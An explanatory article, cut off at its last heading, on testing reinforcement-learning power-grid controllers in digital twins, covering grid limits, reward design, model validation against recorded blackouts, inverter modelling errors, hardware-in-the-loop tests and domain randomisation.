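# Testing learned power-grid controllers in digital twins and handing them live control

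## What is a learned grid controller, and why test it on a digital twin?

A learned grid controller is software that reads measurements from an electricity network and chooses actions, such as opening a switch or raising a generator's voltage setting. It learns its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. Researchers train such controllers to route power around overloaded lines, hold voltage steady and restore supply after a fault. They train them in simulation because a wrong command on a real network can cut off customers or damage equipment. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular grid, kept up to date with measurements from it, so a utility can try a controller on a copy of its own network before using it on the real one.

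### Lines, buses and limits

Power stations generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise that to 230,000 volts or more for the long-distance transmission grid, because high voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. Other transformers lower it again for the distribution grid that supplies homes and businesses. These figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up after the blackout of August 2003. That blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

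Lines meet at substations, where they connect to transformers, generators and customer loads through heavy conductors called busbars, or buses. In a computer model, each bus is a node with its own voltage. Circuit breakers are switches strong enough to interrupt a short circuit.

Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly how strongly each path opposes alternating current, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. If two parallel lines together carry 300 megawatts and the second has twice the impedance of the first, the first carries 200 megawatts and the second 100. If the first line drops out, all 300 shift to the second. A power-flow calculation uses what each generator produces, what each load draws and which switches are closed to compute the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line in the grid.

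Each line has a thermal limit because current heats the conductor, which makes an overhead line stretch and sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, electricity can arc to it. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow divided by the thermal limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. If both lines in the example have a limit of 250 megawatts, their loadings start at 0.8 and 0.4. After the first line drops out, the other's loading rises to 1.2.

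That small grid was therefore within its limits but insecure. Operators guard against this with N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single component. Such a loss is called a contingency. After each one, operators must secure the grid again, because the weakened grid has a new worst case. Under the North American reliability rules that the Task Force described, they had at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that could survive the next loss.

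Voltage must also stay within limits. Engineers quote it in per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 per unit on a 400-kilovolt line is 420 kilovolts. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) gives a typical band of 5% either side of nominal. Low voltage damages motors and can escalate into a voltage collapse, while high voltage can break through insulation. Operators correct voltage mainly by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that builds up electric and magnetic fields. Generators and capacitor banks supply it, and shunt reactors absorb it. Reactive power travels only short distances over heavily loaded lines, so a voltage problem usually needs a remedy close by.

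### The control room and its speeds

SCADA carries measurements from the substations to the control room and commands back to the equipment. In a transmission control room, the measurements feed the energy management system (EMS). Its state estimator works out the values that no instrument measures, its contingency analysis checks whether the grid is N-1 secure in its present state, and its automatic generation control adjusts power stations to follow demand. Distribution control rooms use an advanced distribution management system (ADMS). CenterPoint Energy, the utility that serves Houston, chose an ADMS to replace three older systems that handled network management, outages and distribution SCADA (U.S. Department of Energy, *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration*, 2014).

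Operators depend heavily on this software. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the alarm processor at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14, and the utility's computer support staff did not know until after 14:54, according to the reliability council's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. A learned controller that took its measurements from the same systems would be exposed to the same kind of failure. Engineers can rehearse such failures in a simulator. The one in NREL's *Control Room of the Future*, a project of a US national laboratory, can cut a control room's communication links and show how this affects state estimation and generation control.

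Some disturbances develop too quickly for control-room operators to respond. A grid can become unstable within a few cycles, and one cycle at 60 hertz lasts about 17 milliseconds. Protection relays therefore act automatically. Each relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and trips a breaker within milliseconds, according to fixed settings.

Automatic controls act next, over seconds. They include the voltage regulators on generators and primary frequency control, which adjusts generator output when supply and demand don't match. European rules require primary frequency control to start within 2 seconds and be fully deployed within 30, according to the German university FAU (2025). If frequency still falls too far, automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system. Operators act over minutes, changing generator schedules and switching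 equipment remotely.

Most of the learned controllers under study act on the operators' timescale. Grid2Op, the open-source simulator that the French transmission operator RTE provides for its research competitions, advances in five-minute steps, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The distribution voltage task in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses half-hour steps. Controllers on such schedules could take over some of an operator's decisions but could not replace a relay.

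A controller with a five-minute step would probably not have had a chance to act during the final sequence of the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, that sequence begins at 12:32:57 with the loss of 355 megawatts of generation around Granada. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

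A learned controller might have been useful earlier. Voltages had varied noticeably since 10:30, and operators had to switch Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators, so it was not simply a switching error that software would have fixed. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage.

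### Relieving overloads and holding voltage

The first of a learned controller's two jobs is load balancing, which here means keeping power flows and voltages within limits across the network, not matching generation to demand second by second.

The best-documented remedy for an overloaded line is redispatch, in which one generator lowers its output and another raises its own to shift the flows. This requires producers to be flexible, which costs money. Topology control costs almost nothing by comparison because it uses equipment already in place. An operator can open or close a line, or split a substation. A substation has more than one busbar. When all its connections are on the same busbar, it is a single electrical node. Moving some of them to another busbar splits it into two nodes, which changes the paths available to the current.

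Choosing a topology action is hard because there are so many options. Van der Sar and colleagues report that one competition grid with only 36 substations offered about 65,000. The difficulty of finding the best configuration by exact optimisation can rise very steeply as the grid grows. Conventional methods simplify the problem by considering few substations, leaving out voltage and reactive power, or treating a changing situation as a single snapshot.

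Batteries can also relieve a line by charging on one side of a bottleneck or discharging on the other. To regulate voltage, the controller can adjust generator settings, transformer taps, capacitor banks, solar inverters and battery output.

A learned policy is attractive because most of the computing happens before it goes into service, so it can respond quickly. *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Avery and Young, 2023), a guide from the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, compares this approach with model predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at each decision. Unlike reinforcement learning, model predictive control can guarantee that its solution respects the constraints it was given. Reinforcement learning also often performs worse, according to the guide.

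### One feeder fault, from start to finish

The second job is fault management, which on distribution networks mostly means FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration). In an emergency, it also includes deliberately shedding load.

Suppose a distribution line, called a feeder, runs from a substation through sections A, B, C and D, and a tree branch falls on B. Current surges from the substation through A to the fault, a relay trips the feeder's breaker, and all four sections lose power.

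The FLISR software now compares readings from sensors along the line. Sensors between the substation and B recorded the surge, but those beyond B did not, so the fault must be in B. The software opens the switch at each end of B to isolate it. It then recloses the feeder's breaker, which restores power to A. C and D are undamaged but cut off from the substation. A normally open tie switch beyond D connects to a neighbouring feeder. Before the software closes this switch, an operator or a program has to check that the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra load without overloading or dropping below its voltage limit. Once the switch closes, only customers on B have to wait for repairs, and the crew knows which section to inspect.

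The trade magazine T&D World estimates that searching for the fault by hand can take 45 to 60 minutes, or 20–30% of the outage. Apostolov writes in *FLISR Applications for the Protection of Distribution Systems* that automation often reduces outages from hours to seconds.

The U.S. Department of Energy reported field results for 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. An estimated 270,000 or so fewer customers lost power for more than five minutes than would have without FLISR, and total outage time across customers was an estimated 38 million minutes lower. Fully automatic switching typically took less than a minute, but switching could take five minutes or more when an operator had to validate each action.

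| Mode | Fewer customers interrupted | Fewer customer minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | about 55% | about 53% |
| Operator validates | about 35% | about 47% |

The five-minute threshold probably explains part of the wide gap in the first column. A customer whose supply returns after six minutes still counts as interrupted, though the minutes saved may be nearly the same. The two rows also come partly from different utilities. CenterPoint required validation and Duke Energy ran its system automatically, so differences between their networks may explain some of the rest.

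These systems all use conventional automation rather than reinforcement learning, and the Department of Energy notes that even they needed extensive validation and calibration before running unattended. A learned controller could be useful for choosing which switches to operate when a storm causes several faults at once and several neighbouring feeders could help restore power.

### How a controller learns

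Reinforcement learning has four basic parts. The state is what the controller observes, for example the voltage at every bus. An action is something it can change. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right],$$

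where $s$ is the starting state, $\pi$ the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a factor, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight.

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe an early voltage controller in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on a standard test system with 14 buses and five generators. Its input was the bus voltages and the power flows on lines and transformers. It could set each generator's voltage to 0.95, 0.975, 1.0, 1.025 or 1.05 per unit.

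The reward depended on the resulting bus voltages. Voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit counted as normal, those outside that range as violations, and those below 0.8 or above 1.25 as a breakdown. The score for an episode was the sum of the rewards divided by the number of control steps, so a controller that fixed the problem in one step scored higher than one that needed several.

The controller used a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each trial the training moves that estimate towards

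$$r+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, $s'$. The controller then normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it takes a random one instead, because it cannot discover a better action that it never tries. This is exploration.

Diao and colleagues generated 10,000 operating conditions with each load between 80% and 120% of its original value. Rewards were low for the first few hundred episodes. The controller needed two actions to clear the violations in episode 8, but in episode 5,000 it cleared six violations with one action. When the researchers also removed a random power line in each episode, the controller took several hundred trials to learn to fix most cases in fewer than two actions on average.

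The choice of reward is harder than this example suggests. In *PowerZooJax* the reward is the reduction of energy losses, with a separate count of buses outside the voltage band, and the two conflict: lower losses often push voltages towards the edge of the band. A designer can subtract a penalty for violations, but Akter and Nazaripouya point out that a small penalty leaves violations in place and a very large one makes the controller too cautious. They set the problem up as a constrained one instead,

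$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d_c,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost of voltage violations and $d_c$ the allowance for them. Training adjusts the weight on violations as it goes. The word "expected" matters a good deal here. A policy can meet this constraint on average and still break the voltage limit on a particular afternoon.

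### Why the live grid is no place to practise

At the start of training, a controller has learned nothing about the grid, so its commands are close to random. On a live network, a bad command could overload a line or push customers' voltage out of range. Restricting the controller to actions already known to be safe would remove much of the danger but also limit what it could learn.

The risk remains even after training has gone well. Diao and colleagues tested their trained controller with the exploration rate reduced to 0.001, and near episode 4,100 a single random action caused a sudden drop in reward. At that rate, a controller that makes a decision every five minutes would send the grid a random command about once every three and a half days. Exploration has to be turned off completely before such a controller takes control of a live grid.

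Training also requires a large number of trials. A simulator can run through thousands of situations quickly, while on a real grid they arise only as they occur, and dangerous ones are rare. No operator would take a line out of service 10,000 times to train a controller. The number of trials is a burden even in simulation. Liu and Vergara (2025) designed the method in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* partly to avoid the many central power-flow calculations that training usually requires.

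Old control-room records are a safer source of experience, and Lee and colleagues consider them a good starting point for training a controller. But the records show only what past controllers and operators chose to do, which was usually conservative. To learn what an untried action does, the controller has to try it on something that responds.

### Model, shadow and twin

Simulations differ in how they are connected to the grid they represent. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) uses a common typology from Kritzinger and colleagues. A digital model has no automatic data exchange with the grid, so people update it by hand. A digital shadow continuously receives measurements from the grid but has no automatic control over it. A digital twin receives measurements and also sends commands back to the grid automatically.

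By that standard, the 14-bus system on which Diao and colleagues trained their controller is a digital model, because it receives no data from an actual grid. Liu and David say that people often call digital shadows twins, and that the term now covers even plain models. In *A Review of Digital Twin Technology*, Till, Black and Liu (2023) found one self-described twin that was a 13-node test system with entirely simulated data. Another represented a real system of 40,000 buses and took in live SCADA measurements, but it could calculate only steady-state power flows. A protection system modelled for four physical substations came closer to the full definition. It compares measured values with expected ones and classifies any mismatch as a fault, a broken instrument or a cyberattack. Till and colleagues also count as basic twins the ordinary state estimators and contingency analysis that control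 rooms have used for years.

Utilities use the term "digital twin" loosely, which does little harm in testing as long as everyone knows where the controller's commands go. A controller under test should receive live measurements but send its commands only to the simulation, where they can do no damage. Strictly speaking, this setup is a digital shadow, and it becomes a digital twin only when commands can reach real equipment, which a careful utility allows in stages. Until then, the controller learns and makes mistakes on simulated equipment, and the results are useful only if that equipment responds as the real grid would.

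## How faithful is the twin, and how is that checked?

A twin can be accurate enough for one control task and useless for another. Liu and David point out that a model captures only some properties of the real system and is valid only under a limited set of conditions. For example, a twin might predict every line loading to within 1% but not model how a solar farm behaves in the tenth of a second after a short circuit. So a check of a twin should start with what kind of simulation it runs.

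### Three levels of simulation

The simplest kind of simulation is the power-flow calculation, which covers the grid only once it has settled. If a controller opens a line, the program jumps from the old settled state to the new one without calculating what happens in between or whether the real grid would reach the new state. Grid2Op works this way, with one settled state for each five-minute step.

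Power flow is good enough for many of the decisions a learned controller would make. A conductor takes minutes to heat up, so the settled flow is the right value to compare with its thermal limit. Power flow can be used to test redispatch, topology control for overloads, transformer taps and capacitor settings. It can also show whether the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra load after a feeder fault.

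Dynamic simulation follows the seconds after a change. Its central equation describes how frequency moves when generation and demand differ:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{f_0}{2H}\,(P_m-P_e)$$

Here $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $P_m$ the mechanical power driving the generators and $P_e$ the electrical power drawn from them, both as fractions of rated capacity. $H$ is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their rated output. On a 50-hertz grid where $H$ is 4 seconds, if 5% of generation is suddenly lost, frequency initially falls by about 0.3 hertz per second. Engineers need this kind of simulation to test load shedding and to see whether a disturbance sets off oscillations. They also need it for restoration after a blackout, because reconnecting each block of customers pulls the frequency down.

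Most dynamic simulation programs describe each voltage and current by its size and angle, leave out the shape of the wave, and treat the three phases of the supply as balanced. Omitting the wave's shape mattered little when nearly all power came from large rotating machines. But solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, which build alternating current by switching electronics on and off under the control of software that can react within a fraction of a cycle. Till and colleagues conclude that such equipment requires electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, which calculates the waveform on each phase.

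The finer levels need far more computing. The table assumes typical time steps of 5 milliseconds for dynamic simulation and 50 microseconds for EMT.

| Level | Steps to cover five minutes | Control tasks it can validate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | 1 | Redispatch, overload relief, taps and capacitors, loading after a feeder is resupplied | Frequency, oscillations, the path between settled states |
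| Dynamic | 60,000 | Load shedding, generator voltage control, restoration after a blackout | Waveforms, inverters' inner controls, usually imbalance between phases |
| EMT | 6 million | Riding through faults, relay operation, fast inverter control | Anything absent from the manufacturer's model of the inverter |

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of episodes, so in practice a controller for a large grid will train on fast power-flow simulations. It could then learn a switching action that relieves an overload in every training case but would start an oscillation on the real grid, and the training reward would never penalize it for this. A sensible procedure is to train on the fast simulation and then repeat a selection of the controller's actions, including the most drastic ones, in a dynamic or EMT model.

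### Keeping the twin current

Even the right kind of simulation is no help if it is out of date. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), control-room security tools typically rerun every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them. Each run starts from measurements that are noisy, incomplete and taken at slightly different moments.

A state estimator combines them by looking for the bus voltages and angles, together called $x$, that best explain all the readings at once. The standard method minimises

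$$J(x)=\sum_i \frac{\left(z_i-h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ the value that the network model predicts for it and $\sigma_i$ the typical error of that meter. Accurate meters therefore count for more.

In the earlier example, the second of two parallel lines has twice the impedance of the first. Suppose the meters read 300 megawatts for the total, 206 for the first line and 97 for the second. These readings cannot all be right, because the two line readings add up to 303. In the model, the first line carries twice as much power as the second, so the only unknown is the flow on the second line. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 100.6 megawatts on the second line and 201.3 on the first, and every reading is within 5 megawatts of its fitted value.

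Now suppose the database wrongly gives the two lines the same impedance. The best fit becomes 150.5 megawatts on each, and both line meters appear to be wrong by more than 50 megawatts. An engineer would notice, but might well check the meters instead of the database. If only the total were metered, there would be no discrepancy. The twin would show both lines at a loading of 0.6 when the first was really at 0.8, and a learned controller would act on spare capacity that the first line did not have.

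The estimator also needs the position of every switch. A transmission control room usually keeps a breaker-level model that represents each breaker, isolating switch and busbar section separately. Software then merges everything joined by closed switches into a single node. Planners and many research simulators start from the resulting simplified network. If a switch's recorded position is wrong, perhaps because a crew operated the switch by hand and nobody updated the record, the merged network has the wrong connections.

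The simplified network is good enough for redispatch but can be misleading for topology control, so a topology controller's twin needs to include the breakers. Otherwise, the controller might choose to split a substation in a way that the real breakers cannot produce, or that creates a dangerous arrangement partway through the switching. A fault on a busbar section also disconnects everything attached to that section, and a model without sections cannot show which lines would be disconnected.

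A twin of a distribution network can also have homes on the wrong phase. Many homes connect to only one of the three phases, and utilities' records of which one are often unreliable. Suppose 30 homes draw 4 kilowatts each, and the records put ten on each phase, but 16 are actually on the first. That phase then carries 64 kilowatts instead of the 40 in the twin. If the twin predicts a 3.5% voltage drop along it, the real drop is roughly 5.6%, enough to take a supply that started at nominal voltage below the usual 5% limit. Engineers can often correct the records by comparing each smart meter's voltage over time with the voltage of each phase at the transformer, because voltages on the same phase tend to rise and fall together.

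Some checks compare one program with another. *Digital Twin + AI*, by Choi, Jain and Zhang, describes a twin that reruns contingencies from a control room's real-time analysis, including those that analysis could not fully solve. The twin sorts them by whether they cause no problem, a controlled loss or an uncontrolled one. This can catch numerical failures, but if both programs use the same wrong impedance, their results will match and still be wrong.

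### Replaying a recorded disturbance

A stronger test is whether the twin can reproduce a past disturbance on the grid. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) sets out the procedure. Engineers choose a suitable disturbance, set up a power-flow case that matches conditions just before it, run a dynamic simulation of the same events and compare the result with the recordings. They need to repeat this periodically because new kinds of load and generation change how the system behaves, and because apparently insignificant errors in individual components accumulate.

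When engineers replay a disturbance in a model of the whole grid, they can't easily tell which component caused a mismatch. To check one power station, they can feed the voltage recorded at its connection point into a model of that station alone and compare the simulated output with the recorded output. Errors in modeling the rest of the grid then don't affect the result, because the recorded voltage replaces that part of the model.

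*IBR EMT Model Validation* (Zhang, 2026) describes how ISO New England, the regional grid operator, checks its models of inverter-based plants by playing back recorded fault waveforms. A fault recorder usually captures only a short stretch of waveform before the fault, but a simulated inverter may need several seconds to start up, so the software adds a few seconds of ideal waveform at the beginning. To check the method, the team first played back a waveform taken from a simulation, and the plant model reproduced the original response exactly.

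Zhang's example is a solar plant of about 80 megawatts that failed to ride through a fault a few buses away. Its output dropped to 20 megawatts and took about 50 seconds to recover. The fault recorder captured the drop and SCADA captured the slow recovery, so it took both to describe the event. Zhang ran the original plant model and a tuned version with hypothetical controls. The tuned version is useful for exploring what might have happened inside the plant, but only the plant's owner or manufacturer can confirm whether it has those controls.

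### The blackout that the planning model did not show

The best-known case of validation by replay uses the outage of 10 August 1996, when the western North American grid broke into four islands, affecting 7.49 million customers. Three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, simulated the event with the standard model that utilities across the West used for planning and operating studies (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999, *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*).

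The trouble began when a 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree and tripped, pushing 1,300 megawatts onto other lines. About five minutes later, two more lines failed, and faulty protection began tripping thirteen generating units at the McNary dam one after another. Power on the lines between Oregon and California began swinging about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and those lines disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary unit tripped.

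Given the same events, the standard model showed a stable grid in which the swings died away. The simulated voltages did not decay as the real ones had. After the McNary units tripped, the simulated dip in frequency was only 60% of the recorded one. Power on a large direct-current link to southern California stayed constant in the simulation, but in the real event it had oscillated too.

BPA's engineers needed five changes to reproduce the event:

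- They replaced a crude model of the direct-current link with one that represented its four converter stations and their controls.
- They added automatic generation control, which dynamic studies normally leave out. On the day, it had raised output in places that loaded the stressed lines further.
- They removed the speed governors of large steam turbines, because many such plants do not raise output promptly when frequency falls.
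- They added the slower voltage controls and limits on generators along the lower Columbia River.
- They replaced simple loads in the Northwest and Canada with a mixture that included motors, for air conditioning and irrigation.

They then compared the frequency and damping of the oscillation at three points. Damping measures how fast an oscillation dies away. With zero damping, the oscillation continues at the same size, and with negative damping it grows.

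| Stage | Recorded | Simulated after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillation | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

With damping of −7.62%, each swing is about 62% larger than the one before. The corrected model gives about 49%, which is still a sizeable difference for predicting how long operators have left. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, since a separate analysis of the recordings by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) put the damping near the end at −6.3%, almost exactly the simulated value.

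The match did not settle what had caused the oscillation. PNNL's *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* reports that Powertech's engineers matched the record about as well with simple loads and different adjustments. The direct-current link played an important part in the instability in BPA's model but a very small one in Powertech's. The two models would lead to different remedies, and a controller trained on one could learn actions that would do little good if the other were right. BPA's argument also relied on small timing differences between signals, but PNNL notes that the recording system could delay one channel by up to half a second relative to another.

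Engineers had already met this problem after a 1977 test in which they briefly connected a large resistor to the grid. They found generator settings that fitted the recording well but were physically unrealistic, and realistic settings fitted equally well. PNNL recommends fitting models to many disturbances, to staged tests and to the grid's ordinary background fluctuations, because a model fitted to one event will probably fail to reproduce others. Kosterev (2013), in *System Model Validation*, is more pessimistic about customer loads. He argues that engineers can tune a load model to reproduce past events, but that it can predict future behaviour only in principle, not in detail.

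Replay also requires an accurate account of what happened. PNNL says the list of generators lost on 10 August was still incomplete three months later. After an earlier break-up that July, investigators took about 20 days to discover that a decisive line had tripped.

What I find most relevant for learned control in this history is the direction of the error.

PNNL says that from about 1985, model studies exaggerated the risk of oscillations near 0.7 hertz and understated the slower ones between Canada and California, so most engineers focused on the wrong problem. A controller trained on those models would have been trained too much on the 0.7 hertz oscillations and too little on the slower ones.

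After 1996, the western reliability council required performance tests of power stations, with updates every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Model validation is now also regulated, and FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, describes a petition for a revised standard on it.

Replay cannot test a twin on an event that has no precedent. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the Iberian collapse the first in continental Europe to combine cascading generator disconnections with rising voltage, so engineers had no earlier European recording of such a cascade to test their models against. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method for predicting which overvoltage relays will trip after the first. In a stressed 2,000-bus test system, a cut in renewable output reproduced the sequence of events in Spain, and the method flagged the cut beforehand.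 But the researchers checked the method only against simulations of the same models, which left out direct-current links and several voltage controls, and have yet to compare it with field measurements.

### Inverters that behaved differently from their models

The model errors of 1996 involved a few large pieces of equipment, but today they are spread across hundreds of solar and wind plants. On 9 May 2021, a fault in Texas caused solar plants up to 200 miles away to lose a total of more than 1,100 megawatts of output, even though protection cleared the fault normally. The event is described in *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* by NERC, which sets North American reliability standards. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* describes four earlier disturbances in California in which solar plants behaved in ways the simulation models had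 not shown.

NERC (2025) counts ten large disturbances of this type since 2016, with unexpected reductions totalling nearly 15,000 megawatts. It says poor modelling and poor studies contributed to them. For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in the models. These settings included droop, which determines how much a plant changes its output when frequency changes.

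| Setting | Field value matches the grid-wide model |
|---|---|
| Frequency response switched on or off | 87% |
| Droop when frequency is high | 30% |
| Droop when frequency is low | 46% |
| Frequency at which the response to low frequency begins | 35% |

These figures count the mismatches but don't measure their size, and some may be harmless. Still, most of these plants would respond to high frequency with a different setting from the one in the model. Many owners did not have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants for it. In May 2025 NERC issued a stronger alert asking owners for accurate models and grid planners for documented checks of model quality, according to pv magazine USA's *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation’s power grid reliability council* (2025).

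### Wiring real equipment to the simulation

If the model of a relay or controller is doubtful, hardware-in-the-loop testing can replace it with the real device, connected to a simulated grid.

The simulator has to run in real time. If its time step is 50 microseconds, it must calculate the next voltages and currents within that time. An interface then turns the numbers into signals. For a relay, amplifiers produce voltages and currents like those from substation instruments, while a controller receives messages in the format the control room uses.

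Suppose the simulation now includes a short circuit. The relay detects the surge and closes its trip contact, the interface reads the contact, and the simulator opens the corresponding breaker. The simulated current falls, and the relay receives the new value. The test covers the relay's actual software, settings and reaction time, at no risk to customers.

For a learned controller, the most useful part of the twin may be its communication links. Till and colleagues say that a twin must match the delay and data loss of the real links as well as the electrical values. In training, the controller usually receives data on the effect of each action before choosing the next one, but on a real network that data may arrive too late or not at all.

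If a bus is at 0.94 per unit and each capacitor bank adds 0.04, connecting one bank would correct the low voltage. But if the controller makes three decisions before a new voltage reading arrives, it may connect three banks and push the voltage to 1.06, above the limit. When a message is lost, some software repeats the last reading and some enters a zero. A policy trained on voltages near 1 has no sound basis for responding to a zero.

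Engineers already use hardware-in-the-loop tests for conventional equipment. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* describes inverters that exceeded their rated current during a fault and then tripped. A software update changed how they switched during faults, and hardware-in-the-loop tests confirmed that it worked. Staff had to install the update on site, and did so only at plants that requested it. The plants' electromagnetic transient (EMT) models also needed updating, but a twin that applied the fix everywhere would be wrong about the plants that had not requested it.

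None of the twins that Till and colleagues reviewed was used to test a learned controller. A good test would run the same cases twice, first with instant and complete data and then over the real links with realistic delays and losses. The difference between the two results would show how much the controller depends on perfect communication. Simulating an hour of grid operation this way takes an hour, so these tests suit a selection of difficult cases but are too slow for training. The grid is still simulated, so connecting a real relay doesn't correct errors in the model, such as a wrong line impedance.

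### Training on many versions of the twin

Since some errors will remain after all this checking, a designer can train the controller on many slightly different twins instead of one. This is called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the software draws a new set of values $\xi$ for uncertain quantities such as line impedances, load behaviour, meter errors and message delays. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result across all of them:

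$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on the twin with values $\xi$, and $p(\xi)$ is the range and likelihood of those values. Domain randomisation varies the model of the grid itself as well as the operating conditions. Diao and colleagues varied only the conditions when they trained their voltage controller, by changing the loads and removing lines.

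The two parallel lines show the benefit of training on a range of impedance ratios. Suppose they carry 360 megawatts together. If the second line has exactly twice the impedance of the first, the first carries 240 megawatts, just under its limit of 250, and a controller trained only on that model does not need to act. If the ratio is really 2.4, the first line carries 254 megawatts and is overloaded. A controller trained on ratios between 1.6 and 2.4 would encounter such overloads and could learn to act earlier, but it would also redispatch some power unnecessarily whenever the ratio really was 2.

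How early it acts depends on the objective. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, the first line is overloaded in about 16% of the twins. A policy that maximises average reward may accept those overloads if preventing them would reduce reward too much in the other 84%. The designer can give extra weight to the worst cases, but this makes the controller still more cautious. Developers can also measure a trained controller's tolerance by testing it on a grid with different data, as in the ISO New England tests with wrong line parameters.

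Designers choose the range largely by judgement. Replay errors and field surveys such as NERC's offer some evidence, but many designers will probably settle for a convenient figure like 10% either way. They may also vary each component independently, although real errors are often shared. Five manufacturers account for 83.1% of the inverter capacity in NERC's survey, so a software flaw in one manufacturer's inverters can trip many plants together. Suppose each of 20 plants has a 10% chance of tripping in a given grid fault. If the twin treats those chances as independent, all 20 will practically never trip at once in training, but if the real plants all run the same flawed software, they could trip together in one fault out of ten.

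Randomisation also cannot add a mechanism that the model lacks. The standard western model of 1996 had no automatic generation control and only a crude version of the direct-current link. Varying its line impedances, even by 50%, would not have fixed either problem. A power-flow twin will never produce a growing oscillation, whatever values the software draws, so a controller trained on it gets no practice at stopping one.

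## Which failures should be simulated, and how many tests are enough?

A test case for a learned controller starts from an operating state, meaning the loads, generation and switch positions at one moment. The tester adds a failure, runs the controller on the twin and records what happens to the grid. No single method of choosing states and failures reveals every weakness, so a useful test set combines several methods.

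### Choosing the operating states

Recorded days are the obvious place to start. They contain combinations a modeller might not think of, such as a cold, windless evening with two lines out for maintenance, and they show how operators actually arranged the substations. However, they don't include the solar farms that will connect next year.

*Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) describes a way to generate plausible grid states that have not happened yet. The method uses weather data to simulate years of hourly load and renewable output. A market model determines which power stations run in each hour, and an optimisation adjusts their output so that losing any one component would not break a static limit. Each hour then goes into a database for sampling. The method can represent a changed climate or new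 operating rules, but historical records are a better guide to substation arrangements.

Latin hypercube sampling covers the extremes of each variable with fewer runs than ordinary random sampling. To draw 100 states, the software divides the range of each variable, such as wind output or the load in one region, into 100 slices of equal probability. It uses each slice once and pairs the slices of different variables at random. The sample therefore always includes one of the windiest 1% of hours, which 100 ordinary random draws would miss about 37% of the time. Because the pairing is random, the sample may combine full solar output with midnight demand unless the designer builds in the links between variables. It may also miss a dangerous combination of extremes, even though it includes each extreme separately.

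The risk of a very large blackout can be highest below peak load, so testers shouldn't simulate failures only at the peak. In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) simulated cascading blackouts on a 73-bus test system and found that the risk of very large ones was greatest at about 70% of the standard load. At moderate load the cheapest generators were far from the customers, so important long-distance lines ran closer to their limits.

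### Choosing the failures

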